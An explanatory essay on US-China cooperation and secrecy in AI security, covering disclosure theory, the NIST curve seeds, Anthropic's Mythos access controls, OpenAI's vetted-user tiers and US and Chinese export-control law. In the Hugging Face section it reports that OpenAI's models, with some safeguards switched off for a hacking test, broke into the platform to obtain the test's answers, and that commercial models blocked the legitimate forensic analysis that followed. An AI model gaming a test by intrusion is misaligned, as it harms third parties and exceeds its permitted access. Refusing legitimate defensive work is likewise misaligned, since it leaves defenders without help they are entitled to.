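In an exchange quoted in *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary, so every software defense eventually faces repeated attacks. Swire replied that this fails when the program runs on someone else's machine and the attacker has no continuous access. A rival therefore cannot freely rehearse against detection rules that exist only on an AI laboratory's own servers. But if the laboratory bought its detection software from a commercial vendor and kept the default settings, a rival could buy the same product and practice on its own machines.

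Sharing with a rival state complicates the other half of Swire's model, the benefit to defenders. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and no one can inform only the friendly ones. The companies that build the leading models are few and can warn one another privately, so publishing the details of their systems would do little for defense. If an American laboratory shares a technique with a Chinese one, American officials might not count the Chinese laboratory's better security as a benefit, and they cannot use Swire's model to settle the question. Better security there would make American spying harder, but it would also help keep a dangerous model away from criminals.

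### Secrecy as an extra layer

Kerckhoffs asked for a system that does not *depend* on secrecy, which still allows its owner to keep the details secret. Security engineers who defend obscurity usually argue for designing the system as if the enemy will learn everything, and then making it hard to learn. Intruders who do not know the layout of a network have to explore it, which takes time and sets off alarms. RAND's SL4 combines several layers of security with discretion about how they work.

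People inside the organization may begin to treat the secret as a substitute for fixing the weakness. Outsiders are unlikely to correct them, because secrecy also hides weak security from customers and regulators. Swire argued in his 2001 draft that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies do too because they face no competition. He criticized a bill then before Congress that would have exempted computer security information about critical infrastructure from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption could encourage companies to share warnings, but he doubted that suppliers of weak security would still have enough reason to improve.

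Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes secrecy meant to stop attackers from secrecy meant to beat competitors. An AI developer can have both motives for withholding the same information. If it blacks out a paragraph, readers can't tell whether it did so because a thief could use the text or because customers would leave if they read it. An auditor who reads the full text in confidence and publishes a verdict could reassure customers and a domestic regulator, but a foreign government would have less reason to believe an auditor from the rival country.

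### What anyone can already read

Much security knowledge is already public, and engineers in Beijing can read it as easily as those in California. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs a free online catalog called ATT&CK, which describes techniques that real intruders have used and suggests ways to detect them. A companion catalog, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems. RAND's 2024 report and the draft SL5 standard, which both cover the security of model weights, are also public.

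NIST's general catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, shows how such documents can be useful without exposing anyone. One control requires organizations to limit failed login attempts but lets each choose the number. Another recommends decoys without revealing where any organization has placed them. Thousands of organizations can follow the same text and keep their own settings private.

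Anthropic's reports on its own security name controls such as decoys and limits on outgoing data but leave out most of the settings. Google DeepMind's framework mostly lists target RAND security levels, which are even less useful to a thief but also of little use to a customer.

This weakens the case for keeping the whole field out of talks between rivals, since refusing to discuss a control that NIST publishes for free does not protect a laboratory. It also makes the talks less valuable, because if both delegations discuss only what they could safely publish, much of what they say will already be in print. They could still learn which controls the other side finds practical and agree on how to define the terms in a standard.

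### The mystery of the elliptic-curve seeds

Secrecy also causes distrust when people must rely on a tool that someone else made. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a starting number, or seed, for each curve without explaining where it came from. The resulting suspicion lasted until October 2026.

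Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains why the seeds mattered. The best-known curves have the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

where *p* is a large prime number and "mod *p*" means that only remainders after division by *p* count. Security depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, impractical in the other for nearly every value of *b*. Someone who secretly knew of a few weak values could choose one of them and break the encryption.

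To make this harder, the designers fed the seed into a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, and derived *b* from the output. Nobody could work backward from a weak *b* to a suitable seed. But the NSA could still have tried one seed after another until a weak *b* came up, then published that seed as if it were random. *How to manipulate curve standards (2015)* analyzed this kind of sabotage, using a fictional authority named Jerry who generates a curve and whatever supporting data the public will accept.

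Jerry Solinas of the NSA generated the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves. He said that they came from hashing a humorous English sentence, which he could no longer remember. Steve Weis asked NIST for the source material in a freedom-of-information request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, and the agency replied in September 2019 that it had no documents. People also had good reason to be suspicious, because the NSA had put a backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

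*Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's model Claude discovered how the seeds had been generated. The programmer had given the current time to an ordinary random number generator and tried its outputs in order until one produced a valid curve. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure, reproduced the result and paid the reward he had announced three years earlier, as he reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

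The explanation leaves the NSA very little room to have cheated. Even if the agency could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 candidates after it, it would have had about a billion seeds to choose from, or 30 bits of freedom. The theory that worried people, which two critics of the curves described in 2017, relied on 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many seeds. It is still unexplained why the procedure produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, but Valsorda's estimate of 30 bits already makes a generous allowance for this.

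The silence about the seeds probably did real but modest harm. Cook writes that suspicion held back adoption of the curves, while Anthropic says that most researchers already trusted them. Valsorda agrees that practitioners had no serious concerns, but thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography. The curves were still popular enough to protect much of the web. The harm was also unnecessary, because the seeds were public and explaining them in 2000 would not have helped an attacker.

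A Chinese laboratory that received an American tool for guarding weights would have far more reason for suspicion than NIST's mostly friendly readers had. Its engineers would want to know where every fixed number in the code came from. The Americans would need written records to answer them, since even Solinas, who chose his seeds in good faith, misremembered how he had done it.

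## Why is AI research for cyber defense hard to separate from attack?

Good records might convince engineers in Beijing that an American security tool contains no hidden trap, but they would not determine how each country then uses the tool. A program that finds software flaws for the owner to repair will find the same flaws for an intruder. Whether it does good or harm depends largely on whether the owner repairs the flaws before an intruder exploits them.

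### From a crash to a patch

Suppose a hospital program for viewing X-rays sets aside memory for a patient's name of up to 100 characters but never checks the length. A researcher opens a file with a 5,000-character name, and the program crashes because the extra text has overwritten neighboring memory. The maintainer adds a length check and uses the file to confirm that the program no longer crashes. An attacker could start from the same file and replace the extra characters with instructions for the computer to carry out. Turning the crash into a working attack can take real skill, but anyone who has the file knows where to look.

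Defenders want the file too, because it proves that the flaw is real and later tests the repair. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined seven AI systems from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The systems had to build a "proof of vulnerability", an input that makes a program fail. They mostly wrote their patches from such a proof, then ran the input again to test them. Three systems also tried patching without a proof, but their designers limited or delayed those patches because they were riskier. Removing the part of a system that triggers flaws would therefore make its repairs less reliable.

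A developer would also struggle to build a model that programs well but cannot find flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Claude Mythos Preview's security skills to its general coding ability, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its weaknesses.

### Who learns first, and who patches first

Security specialists call a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about a zero-day. Suppose the maker, once told, needs 20 days to write and test a patch, and the slowest customers take another 30 days to install it. An attacker who learns of the flaw needs three days to build a working attack. The slowest customers are then exposed for very different lengths of time:

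| When the attacker learns of the flaw | Days of exposure |
|---|---|
| 100 days before the maker | 147 |
| The same day as the maker | 47 |
| The day the patch comes out | 27 |
| After every customer has installed the patch | 0 |

Attackers often learn of a flaw on the day the patch comes out, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Writing patches faster does not reduce the time these attackers have, because customers would still take just as long to install them. If AI cut the maker's patch-writing time from 20 days to one, an attacker who learned of the flaw on the same day as the maker would have 28 days to use it instead of 47, but an attacker who learned of it from the patch would still have 27.

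AI has sped up the first steps much more than the last. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so organizations with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching them. Companies that run power or water systems may take especially long to patch their systems. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reports that many use customized equipment on which they struggle to test patches, and which they may not be able to patch at all.

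A method for finding flaws is therefore safest to share with a rival after defenders have used it and customers have installed the repairs. Sharing is also safer when the method works on software that both countries use, because Chinese engineers who publicly repair a flaw in it protect Americans too. They would have no systems of their own to protect by repairing a control program that only American water companies run.

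### Why governments keep some flaws secret

Intelligence agencies look for flaws too, and they cannot use one for long after reporting it to the maker. When a US agency finds a flaw that is not publicly known, a board with members from the intelligence agencies, the military, law enforcement and civilian departments decides whether to tell the maker. This is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its charter in 2017. The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attack could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. It weighs these risks against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations. Under the charter, the board should disclose a flaw unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and it must reconsider each secret flaw at least once a year. But agreements with foreign partners or private sellers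 can restrict what the government may disclose.

Outsiders cannot judge how the board strikes this balance. In its first public count, for 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws, ten of which it had first reviewed in earlier years. It did not say how many it was keeping. China's government is also well placed to collect flaws, because its rules require companies to report them to a ministry within 48 hours.

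A software flaw that a government keeps secret can end up being used by criminals. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack tool in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England.

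Keeping a software flaw secret is useful to a government only while nobody else finds it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 percent of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. At that rate, a flaw has about an 84 percent chance of staying secret for three years. If AI tools raised the rate to 50 percent a year, a figure used here only for illustration, the chance would fall to 12.5 percent. A large rise would give governments less reason to keep flaws secret and more reason to repair them.

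For now, a government that helps a rival find flaws may lose its own ways into the rival's networks. This would also undermine a joint search, because each side would have a reason to withhold some of the flaws it found. If American and Chinese teams examined the same program and each reported 90 flaws, neither could tell whether the other had found only 90, or had found 100 and given the best ten to its intelligence service.

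The same AI model can be used for both defense and attack. Companies use Anthropic's Mythos to repair their software, while Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use it in operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to doubt that research on such a model is purely defensive.

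### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

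On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, chosen largely because others depend on their software or services. The company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to join.

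At an unofficial "track II" meeting in Singapore, however, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos, and they refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays the story from the New York Times, whose US government sources thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The exchange alarmed the White House National Security Council.

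The refusal made sense because a Chinese intelligence service could have used Mythos to search American software while thousands of known flaws were still unpatched. Chinese companies could still benefit from the model without having access to it, because anyone in China who updates Linux or a web browser gets the repairs made by Glasswing partners. But they could not use Mythos to check the software they write themselves.

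US allies soon lost access too. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic staff, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview, but that ENISA was cut off.

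The dispute behind the order was partly about what counts as defense. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government believed someone had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. It said the demonstration had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government's letter contained no details. But if Anthropic's description is accurate, officials treated a request that programmers make every day as a security failure.

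The administration, by contrast, said that Amazon had raised concerns about the safeguards and that Anthropic had not responded seriously, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On June 26 the Commerce Department let a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) puts the number of organizations at more than 100, and Chatham House notes that all were American. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

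### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI admits many more people but gives them different levels of access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program covers thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Members have to prove who they are and use logins that resist phishing. Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk are among the companies working with OpenAI on it.

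OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels of access differ. When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 for a working demonstration of a published flaw in web software, the system blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. A vetted defender got the demonstration, but GPT-5.5 refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group doing authorized attack tests, did run it. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so it did not expect the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

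Defenders and attackers may make identical requests, so the system distinguishes them by looking at the user and the target. This works reasonably well for a bank's security team, which OpenAI can identify and monitor. It works less well for a laboratory in a rival country, because checking the engineers' identities does not stop their government from demanding the results.

Rationing access gives defenders only a limited head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Chatham House argues that restrictions cannot fully stop such technology from spreading, and that shutting out allies weakens the cooperation needed in a crisis. A few months still help if defenders use them to install patches, but a control that also shuts out ENISA wastes part of that time, because European organizations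 have to fix their systems too.

### The AI Cyber Challenge gave its tools to everyone

The US government had already tried the opposite approach. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to develop systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The agencies then arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use, including people in rival countries.

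The contest began with 42 teams. In the final, each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models, and its system ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real programs, most modeled on past flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of these and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that were already in the programs and produced patches for 11 of them. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won and received $4 million.

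DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, assessment of a bug report or bundle of related findings as a task. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. That is still much less than some of the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting a single flaw, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

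The results also depended less on advanced AI than the headlines suggested. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer, a program that bombards software with varied inputs until it breaks, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions. Given a proof of each flaw, a general coding assistant produced valid patches for 33. Team Atlanta gained much of its lead while rival systems were down. A system that reliably applied basic methods would have finished in the top three.

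By March 2026 the finalists had used their tools outside the contest to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000 in follow-up prizes, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Members of the teams describe their tools as much cheaper than commercial models, although some of them sell competing services. Team Atlanta is also working with the Linux Foundation on common standards for such systems, according to Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community*. Power and water companies have been slower to take an interest. Theori, which finished third, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organizations.

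DARPA could publish the tools partly because they were built for code that anyone can read. Attackers could already search the same code, and the tools contain no map of a company's network or list of its unpatched machines. The maintainers of a popular program can also fix it for every country at once.

Publishing the systems still carried a risk. Nick Reese, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers could gain from the same tools. DARPA's figures cover only what the teams found and repaired, not any other flaws that attackers may have found with the published systems. But the risk is probably smaller than with Mythos, because attackers already had methods that could find many of the flaws in the contest.

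### An American victim and a Chinese model

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The company detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the attack by using AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models that run on the providers' servers. But the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies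 the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own computers. The staff used it to work out the sequence of events, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company's systems.

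According to OpenAI (2026), the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. They broke in to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills, for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of their safeguards. Hugging Face, which is also an American company, had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access program.

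Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, takes this as evidence against treating AI security as a zero-sum contest between countries. He argues that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused to help. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors, but he wants policymakers to judge models by how they perform in particular situations rather than by their country of origin, using tests designed by working security staff.

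The incident supports Sherman's narrow point about bans better than it supports a general case for cooperation, because Hugging Face and Z.ai did not share research. Z.ai had published a finished model, and Hugging Face used it without revealing anything about its own network to Z.ai. Sherman also credits GLM 5.2 with helping to detect the breach, but Hugging Face reports using it only for the analysis afterward. The American models never did that analysis, so nobody knows whether they would have done it better.

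OpenAI's program allows approved defenders to analyze malicious software, so Hugging Face could perhaps have used an American model if it had joined earlier. But it would then have sent its attack logs and stolen credentials to the company whose models had broken in. Hugging Face recommends that defenders set up a capable model on their own computers before an attack, and this model could come from any country. Hugging Face also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

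GLM 5.2 would have been a riskier choice if the intruders had worked for the Chinese government, because its developer might have trained it to overlook certain traces. Running the model on private computers can keep data from leaking, but it does not remove this risk, so investigators would have to check the model's conclusions with other tools. Attackers can also download GLM 5.2 and run it without a provider watching. For Chinese defenders, its release provides a model that can investigate a break-in, which removes one reason to ask for American models.

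## What do export controls forbid researchers to share?

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM 5.2, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that it considers a risk to national security. From then on, an American engineer needed a government license to email the company even harmless unpublished code. The engineer could still post the same code on a public website, where Z.ai could download it.

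### How an export control works

Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software or knowledge to another country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether an export needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

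BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each kind a code. Most products are not on the list and can go to most buyers without a license, though usually not to an organization on the Entity List. BIS also sorts countries into groups. China is in D:1, for national security concerns, and D:5, for countries under a US arms embargo. Even a listed item may qualify for a "license exception", a standing permission with conditions. Anyone who willfully breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison.

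The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts it as a "deemed export" when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. If a laboratory in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese citizen on its staff, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule does not cover releases to US permanent residents, or releases of object code, the form of a program that a machine runs.

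The controls do not apply to published information. *Published*, a section of the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), exempts software and technology that anyone can get without restriction, for example from a website, a library or an open conference. An author can also send a draft to a foreign co-author or journal before publication, as long as the author intends to make it public if the journal accepts it.

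The same finding can therefore be legal to publish and illegal to send privately, even though a public paper reaches Chinese intelligence as surely as an email does. A license cannot keep secret what anyone can download, and the exclusion for published work also protects free speech, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

Fundamental research that researchers intend to publish is exempt even while they are still working on it. BIS does not extend the exemption to controlled technology that someone releases to them for the research. If a company lends a university a controlled attack tool, the tool remains controlled even though the resulting paper is exempt.

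### How intrusion software came under control

The controls that matter most for cyber defense come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use items to control. Russia and the United States are members, but China is not. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software" to its control list, partly to keep commercial spyware away from repressive governments. Intrusion software avoids detection or defeats a device's protections to take or change data, or to make the device run someone else's instructions.

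The members controlled the products that generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, which would have made anyone who carried an infected laptop abroad an exporter. The controls therefore covered the know-how for writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, but not the exploit itself.

In May 2015, BIS proposed requiring a license to send these items to any country except Canada (BIS 2015). Security researchers protested that this would cover their everyday work. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a license to explain to the company how an attacker could exploit it. Academics pointed out that the exemption for published work would not cover the private messages they exchange while working out a finding. According to Learn Export Compliance,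 a trade website, the proposal drew a large number of comments, and many commenters warned that its broad wording would discourage "white hat" research, in which people look for flaws to get them fixed.

The government dropped the proposal and went back to Wassenaar. According to its later notice on GovInfo, the members published three changes in December 2017. The changes limited the control on products to those for "command and control" of intrusion software, exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident, and exempted certain products, such as those that only deliver software updates.

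BIS put the revised controls into US law with an interim rule in October 2021 and settled the details in *Information Security Controls* (2022). The rule created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets Americans send most of the controlled items to most countries without applying for a license. For nearly 40 countries, including China, ACE has what Law360 (2022) calls a complex series of limitations and conditions.

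### How License Exception ACE treats China

The ACE exception is stricter for the Chinese government than for other recipients in China. Under eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, nobody may use the exception to send a controlled item to a Chinese "government end user", even to help repair a flaw. The term covers government departments, government-operated research institutions, and anyone acting on their behalf. It also covers utilities and transport companies in which the government owns at least 25 percent of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board.

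Under ACE, US subsidiaries, banks, insurers and hospitals in China may receive most intrusion-related items. Other private organizations there may receive controlled items only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explains that the item must be exchanged to make a repair and that the recipient must be responsible for that repair, so a general aim of improving a customer's security does not qualify.

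The rule restricts software more tightly than information. Someone can share the know-how behind an exploit to get a flaw repaired without falling under the control, even if the recipient is a government body responsible for the repair, but sending that body a controlled attack program requires a license.

ACE also permits deemed exports to Chinese citizens in the United States unless they are acting for the Chinese government. A laboratory in California can therefore show a controlled tool to a Chinese engineer on its staff, but it may need a license to send the tool to the same engineer if the engineer moves back to Beijing. Regardless of the country, no one may use ACE if they know or have reason to know that the recipient will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

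In one example from the BIS guide, an American incident responder plans to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a country in group D:1, which includes China. The partner then mentions that a few government officials and their technical consultants will attend. ACE would cover the partner's own staff, but the American needs a license if the officials or consultants may receive controlled material. The unofficial meetings between rivals described earlier could easily have the same problem, since many Chinese think tanks and universities belong to the state.

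### One storage test under the US rules

Suppose a researcher in California writes a tool that tests whether an intruder could copy model weights from a storage server. A colleague in Beijing, who works for a private AI company that is not on the Entity List, would like to see it.

The researcher doesn't need a license to publish a paper and post the code for anyone to download, even though a Chinese intelligence officer could then read both as easily as the colleague could. The researcher could also send the colleague the draft first, as a co-author, if they really intend to publish. Published encryption software has to meet further conditions, so the researcher should check any part of the tool that encrypts data.

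If the researcher sends the code privately, whether it is controlled depends on what the code does. According to the BIS guide, a scanner that only reports badly configured servers is not controlled, because it does not exploit the flaws or extract data. A tool that evades the server's monitoring, installs an exploit and copies out a sample of the weights is probably controlled, because it delivers and operates intrusion software.

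| What the researcher shares | Engineer at a private company in Beijing | The same engineer on a visit to California | Scientist at a state-run institute in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper and code | No license | No license | No license |
| Private scanner that only finds flaws | Usually no license | Usually no license | Usually no license |
| Private tool that breaks in and copies data | License, unless the engineer is responsible for repairing the flaw | Usually no license, but the engineer cannot simply take the code home | License, even to repair a flaw |

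The exception for repairs would help if the colleague ran security for a company that used the vulnerable server, but not if the two only wanted to compare methods for testing storage. Many attack-testing tools also encrypt their traffic, and BIS usually classifies those as encryption products, which have their own license exception and limits on government users.

The researcher could also demonstrate the tool without handing it over. According to the guide, running attack-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, even when the client is abroad. The colleague could set up a practice server, let the researcher attack it from California and read the results. The researcher would need to be careful explaining how the attack works, because unpublished instructions for developing intrusion software are also controlled. Criminal trade-secret law would also apply if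 the code belonged to the researcher's employer.

### Controls on the weights themselves

Model weights were not on the control list until January 2025, when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mainly restricted advanced chips, but it also created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, the entry covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations and required a license to send their weights anywhere in the world.

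At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, a data center with 100,000 chips would reach this threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* exempted published weights but extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States. The control covered only the weights themselves, so a developer could still have shared a paper on protecting them.

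Companies would have had to comply from May 15, 2025, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. But Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that a senior Commerce official told enforcement staff that month to ignore the whole rule. The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another year and a half.

To restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security does not have to announce such letters or ask for comments, and that it had used them before to block chip sales to China.

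Bloomberg published the letter four days later. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation was an odd choice because the order also shut out citizens of allied countries, and the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

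The order's legality depends largely on whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. The essay in Harvard Law Review argues that it probably does not, because the user never receives the weights or source code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a user can distill the model by asking enough questions. But a programmer can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, and the deemed-export rule still does not cover object code. The government could also argue, as Rozenshtein discusses, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. That argument supports blocking those answers more than it supports blocking every foreign user.

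The government had a stronger case for restricting the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export control. Employees who work with the weights directly can copy or inspect them, so giving a foreign employee access looks much more like a release of technology. But Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers who could fix the problem that worries the government. Security teams would face the same difficulty, because foreign engineers may have to handle the weights to protect them.

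A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. The government lifted the restrictions a week later (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), which probably removed most of the reason for a court to settle the question. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

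As of December 2026, the US control list no longer has an entry for model weights. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal removed 4E091, the entry for weights. Unpublished weights are probably still "technology" under the general rules, so a developer would need a license to send them to an organization on the Entity List or to a military intelligence agency. Commerce could send another letter at any time.

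The November rule restricts one kind of remote use by requiring a license to export advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. This license applies to the chips, so the rule leaves open whether remote use of a model is an export.

### What China's law allows a researcher to send back

Chinese law restricts the colleague in Beijing too. China's government keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. A revision in August 2020 added personalized recommendation technology while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok. It also listed methods for finding software vulnerabilities as requiring a license. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when Chinese citizens or organizations give controlled items to foreigners, which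 resembles the American idea of a deemed export.

The rules on vulnerabilities are stricter still, because since September 2021 China has forbidden people to give undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organizations or individuals, except the maker of the product. If the colleague used the Californian tool to find a new flaw in an American company's storage server, the colleague could tell that company but not the researcher who wrote the tool. If the flaw were in a product made by the colleague's own company, the 48-hour reporting rule would also apply. An American who shares a method for finding flaws must therefore expect the Chinese government to learn about some of the flaws found with it before anyone has repaired them.

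Data from real attacks may be harder to share than methods. Chinese companies must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and logs from a power grid or a telephone network could easily qualify. Rules from March 2024 exempt data from academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data, but this exemption helps researchers share artificial test data more than real logs. The Data Security Law also forbids anyone to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

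Both countries thus let a person who finds a flaw report it privately to the product's maker, which is enough to get many flaws fixed. A joint research project would also require the two teams to tell each other what they have found, and both countries restrict that.

### Do the exemptions leave enough room for defense?

When BIS created ACE, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the rule "appropriately tailored" to avoid impeding legitimate cybersecurity work, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2021). Other law firms disagreed about whether it was. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* called the controls complex but found that they broadly authorize vulnerability disclosure, network testing and incident response. Steptoe objected that a rule aimed at malicious activity still imposed compliance obligations and costs on the cybersecurity community.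 Both firms wrote when the rule was new, and law firms have some interest in telling clients that rules are complicated.

Researchers can share most work on weight security under the exemptions, and often they do not need one. Limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and hidden watermarks are not tools for breaking into computers. BIS also does not count commercial products that detect intrusions as surveillance equipment, so a laboratory could usually send a private company in China an unpublished method for detecting theft. A laboratory that refused would mainly do so for the reasons discussed earlier, such as to avoid revealing how it monitors its own systems.

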